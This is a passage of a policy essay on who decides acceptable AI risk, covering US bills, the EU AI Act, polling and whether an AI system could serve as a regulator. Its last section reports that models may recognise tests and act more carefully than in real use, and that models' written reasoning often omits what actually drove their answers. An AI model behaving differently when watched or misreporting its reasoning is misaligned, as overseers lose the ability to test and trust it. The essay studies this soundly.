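| FRONTIER Act, regular review | Private verifiers under Commerce rules | Catastrophic risk that outweighs benefits | Developer, to its verifier | Yes, of any kind | July bill not passed; revised version published |
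| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary, after a provisional order | Not in the trigger | Same |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government, before any order | Not in the trigger | Unpublished draft that leaked; company to revise it |
| Amodei's outline | Government | Risky training | Depends on drafting | Depends on drafting | Essay |
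| SANDBOX Act | White House science office and other agencies | A company's request for a waiver | Company, but silence counts as consent | Yes | Introduced; not law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, then national authorities | Remaining risk that is not acceptable | Provider | Not listed | In force; most duties postponed |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Provider, then European Commission | Serious concern about systemic risk | Provider at first, then Commission | Not listed | In force |

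None of the US proposals is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills expire when a Congress ends, so unless supporters pass something in the next few weeks, they will have to start again in January, when Democrats will control Congress. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has set out six principles for legislation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*).

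### Who judges acceptable risk under the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and regulates "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit and medical devices. A company that provides a high-risk system must design it to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. The Act requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable".

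That phrase does not specify who judges. In practice the provider does, because most providers assess their own compliance, although some products need an outside assessment. National authorities can later act against a system that endangers people, even if it meets every requirement, but they would usually do so after it is in use. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone most of these duties until December 2027.

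An earlier draft of the EU's AI Act would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued that this was unworkable, because a provider can nearly always do a little more. They preferred a standard of reasonableness that weighs costs and benefits openly. They also argued that these judgments need guidance from regulators and input from the people affected, since they depend on values. The final text requires providers to reduce risks only as far as is technically feasible, but it still leaves the first judgment to the provider.

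The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with weapons or a loss of control. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how to do this. Under the code, each company defines levels of risk, decides which are acceptable, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the model is within those limits. Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

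The Commission can examine a model and, if it has serious concerns, require more safeguards or a recall. It has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026. So a public body can overrule the company's choice, but it starts from limits the company set.

This is hard to reconcile with the *Pfizer* ruling that political institutions must decide what risk is unacceptable. European legislators could answer that they made the political choice when they required risk to be acceptable and gave the Commission power to intervene. But "acceptable" gives even less guidance than "requisite to protect the public health", which at least includes the limit's purpose. If two developers choose different limits for the same danger, Europeans will bear different risks for reasons that voters never approved.

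### What the public says about AI risk

Most Americans are worried about AI. In the October 2026 AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival.

These answers are useful to legislators because they suggest that a law requiring more caution would be popular and that doing nothing would not match most people's wishes, but an agency can't determine from them which models to stop.

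Public concern about AI is a difficult guide for an agency because it mixes what people believe with what they value. Suppose one person thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and would accept a 5% chance for its benefits. Another thinks the chance is 1% and would accept only 0.01%. Both might tell a pollster that they are very concerned. If an agency then found that the true chance was 2%, the first person would want development to continue and the second would want it to stop. The agency needs to know how much risk each person would accept, which the poll didn't record.

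The question about pace has a different problem. People may think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs, schools, electricity prices or extinction, and each worry would call for a different policy. The question also didn't mention any downsides of slowing down. Some of the 64% might change their minds if a slower pace meant waiting several more years for a cancer treatment, or if they thought China would not slow down too.

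A threshold would be hard to work out even with perfect information about the risk. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines that AI makes people 10% richer every year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop using it at any time and keep its gains. It should continue as long as another year's extra income is worth more than the added chance of death. When to stop depends on how quickly extra income comes to matter less to people as they get richer.

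If each doubling of income always adds the same amount to well-being, then with Jones's figure for the value of life, society should use AI for 40 years. People would be about 55 times as rich if they survived, but there would be a 33% chance that everyone would die. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, society should stop after about four and a half years. People would be 57% richer, and the chance of extinction would be about 4%.

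Both assumptions are common in economics, but the acceptable risk under one is more than seven times that under the other. The model leaves out much, including medical advances, which Jones finds could justify more risk, and the value of future generations, which could justify much less. Still, it shows that an agency told to ensure that "benefits outweigh risks" can't follow that instruction without choosing one of these assumptions, a choice Congress will not have made for it.

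A citizen panel like South Korea's could gauge the public's tolerance for risk better than a poll if its members had to say what chance of a given disaster they would accept for a given benefit. Their answers would still be rough, since people find tiny probabilities hard to think about. But knowing whether an informed public would accept a 1 in 100 chance or only a 1 in 100,000 chance would narrow an agency's choices considerably.

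### Governments that build or use AI

In the cases so far, the agency judges risks that companies create. When a government builds or uses AI itself, it both creates the risk and judges it, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. The FRONTIER Act and the EU AI Act largely leave this case out. The July bill excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU law does not cover systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

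This problem can cause serious harm even without advanced AI, as it did in Australia. From 2015, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later called Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid welfare. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. Anyone with irregular work could seem to owe money, and the burden was on them to disprove the debt. The government had expected to save about A$1.7 billion, but in 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people. Ministers could see the savings from the start, but they acknowledged the errors only after years of complaints and court cases.

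In the United States, a 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI and monitor it in use. National security systems are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements if following them would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's critical work, so the official who decides whether the AI is safe enough works for the agency that wants to use it.

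The problem would be much larger if the government took over developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) analyzes this scenario for the United States and proposes seven safety features. Its design includes a board that Congress would create, so that the people running the project would not be the only ones judging its dangers.

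A board would help only if it could see what the project was doing and had some power to stop it. Congress also created the expert committee on reactor safety, but the NRC has just narrowed that committee's work. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the members of any board that exercised executive power. Congress might be better able to protect the members of a board that only advised, but the project could ignore their advice. Secrecy would make this worse, because the press, interest groups and voters could not object to a program they did not know about.

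The Institute for Law and AI, a research group, has published a different proposal, under which Congress would have to approve high-risk government uses of AI. This resembles the REINS Act, but inaction by Congress would have the opposite effect, because the government couldn't use a risky system until Congress voted for it. So a slow and divided legislature protects the public better from dangers the government creates than from dangers the government is trying to control.

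Requiring Congress to approve high-risk uses of AI might delay a system that would have found tax fraud or warned of a cyberattack. Somebody would also have to decide which uses were high-risk, and an agency that wanted to avoid a vote would have a reason to understate its system's risks. Approval would work best if the statute itself listed a few high-risk uses, such as systems that can use lethal force or cut off people's benefits without a human decision.

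### Could an AI system be the agency?

A government could go further and let an AI system make regulatory decisions. Caputo (2025) considers how administrative law, which controls agencies, could apply when people hand governance decisions to AI systems. The comparison with agencies is natural because the legislature would again be setting a goal for a better-informed decision-maker.

Much of the theory about agencies also applies to AI systems. Like an agency, an AI system can pursue an incomplete goal at the expense of whatever the goal omits. The legislature may not know how far the system's aims differ from its own, and Armstrong's result suggests that it should give the system less discretion in that case. A risk ceiling would work the same way for an AI system as for an agency. Requiring proposed decisions to be published for comment could expose errors made by software as well as by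 officials.

In some ways, an AI system would be easier to examine than a human regulator. In an afternoon, a tester can have a model decide the same drug application a thousand times with small changes, which nobody can do with an FDA reviewer. If the model approved the drug at a 2% chance of liver failure and refused it at 3%, its threshold would lie between the two. Legislators could then compare that threshold with the one they wanted before giving the system any power.

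These tests are reliable only if the system behaves the same way in real use. A model may recognize a test and act more carefully than it would otherwise. Officials also behave better during inspections, but their colleagues see how they act the rest of the time.

Requiring reasons is also a weaker control on AI models than on agencies. Courts review an agency's explanation partly because writing one forces officials to think, and partly because other people can check it against the record. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested AI models on questions that contained hints about the answers. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Newer models may differ. Officials also hide their real reasons, but a court can question them under oath and read their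 emails, whereas a model's written reasoning may be the only explanation available.

An agency's staff can restrain its leader. They can testify against the agency's decisions, as the Atomic Energy Commission's engineers did, and they can leak information, resign or refuse an illegal order. A leader who knows this has to be more careful. Replacing the staff with an AI system that did whatever the leader asked would remove that restraint. A system that refused some orders would restore some of it, but the public would then depend on the system's judgment about when to refuse.

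Mistakes by an AI system would also be less varied. Suppose 1,000 officials decide similar cases, and each has a 1% chance of misunderstanding a new danger. About ten of them will get it wrong, and their decisions will look odd beside the others. If one AI system decides all 1,000 cases with the same 1% chance, the average number of errors is the same. But there is now a 1% chance that every decision is wrong, which would leave no correct ones to compare them with. Running the system again to check its refusals would cost almost nothing, but the system would probably repeat the mistake.

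Congress could abolish the Atomic Energy Commission because other people knew how reactors worked and could staff a new agency. A government that relied on an AI system for long enough might no longer have officials who could do the work or tell whether the system was doing it well.
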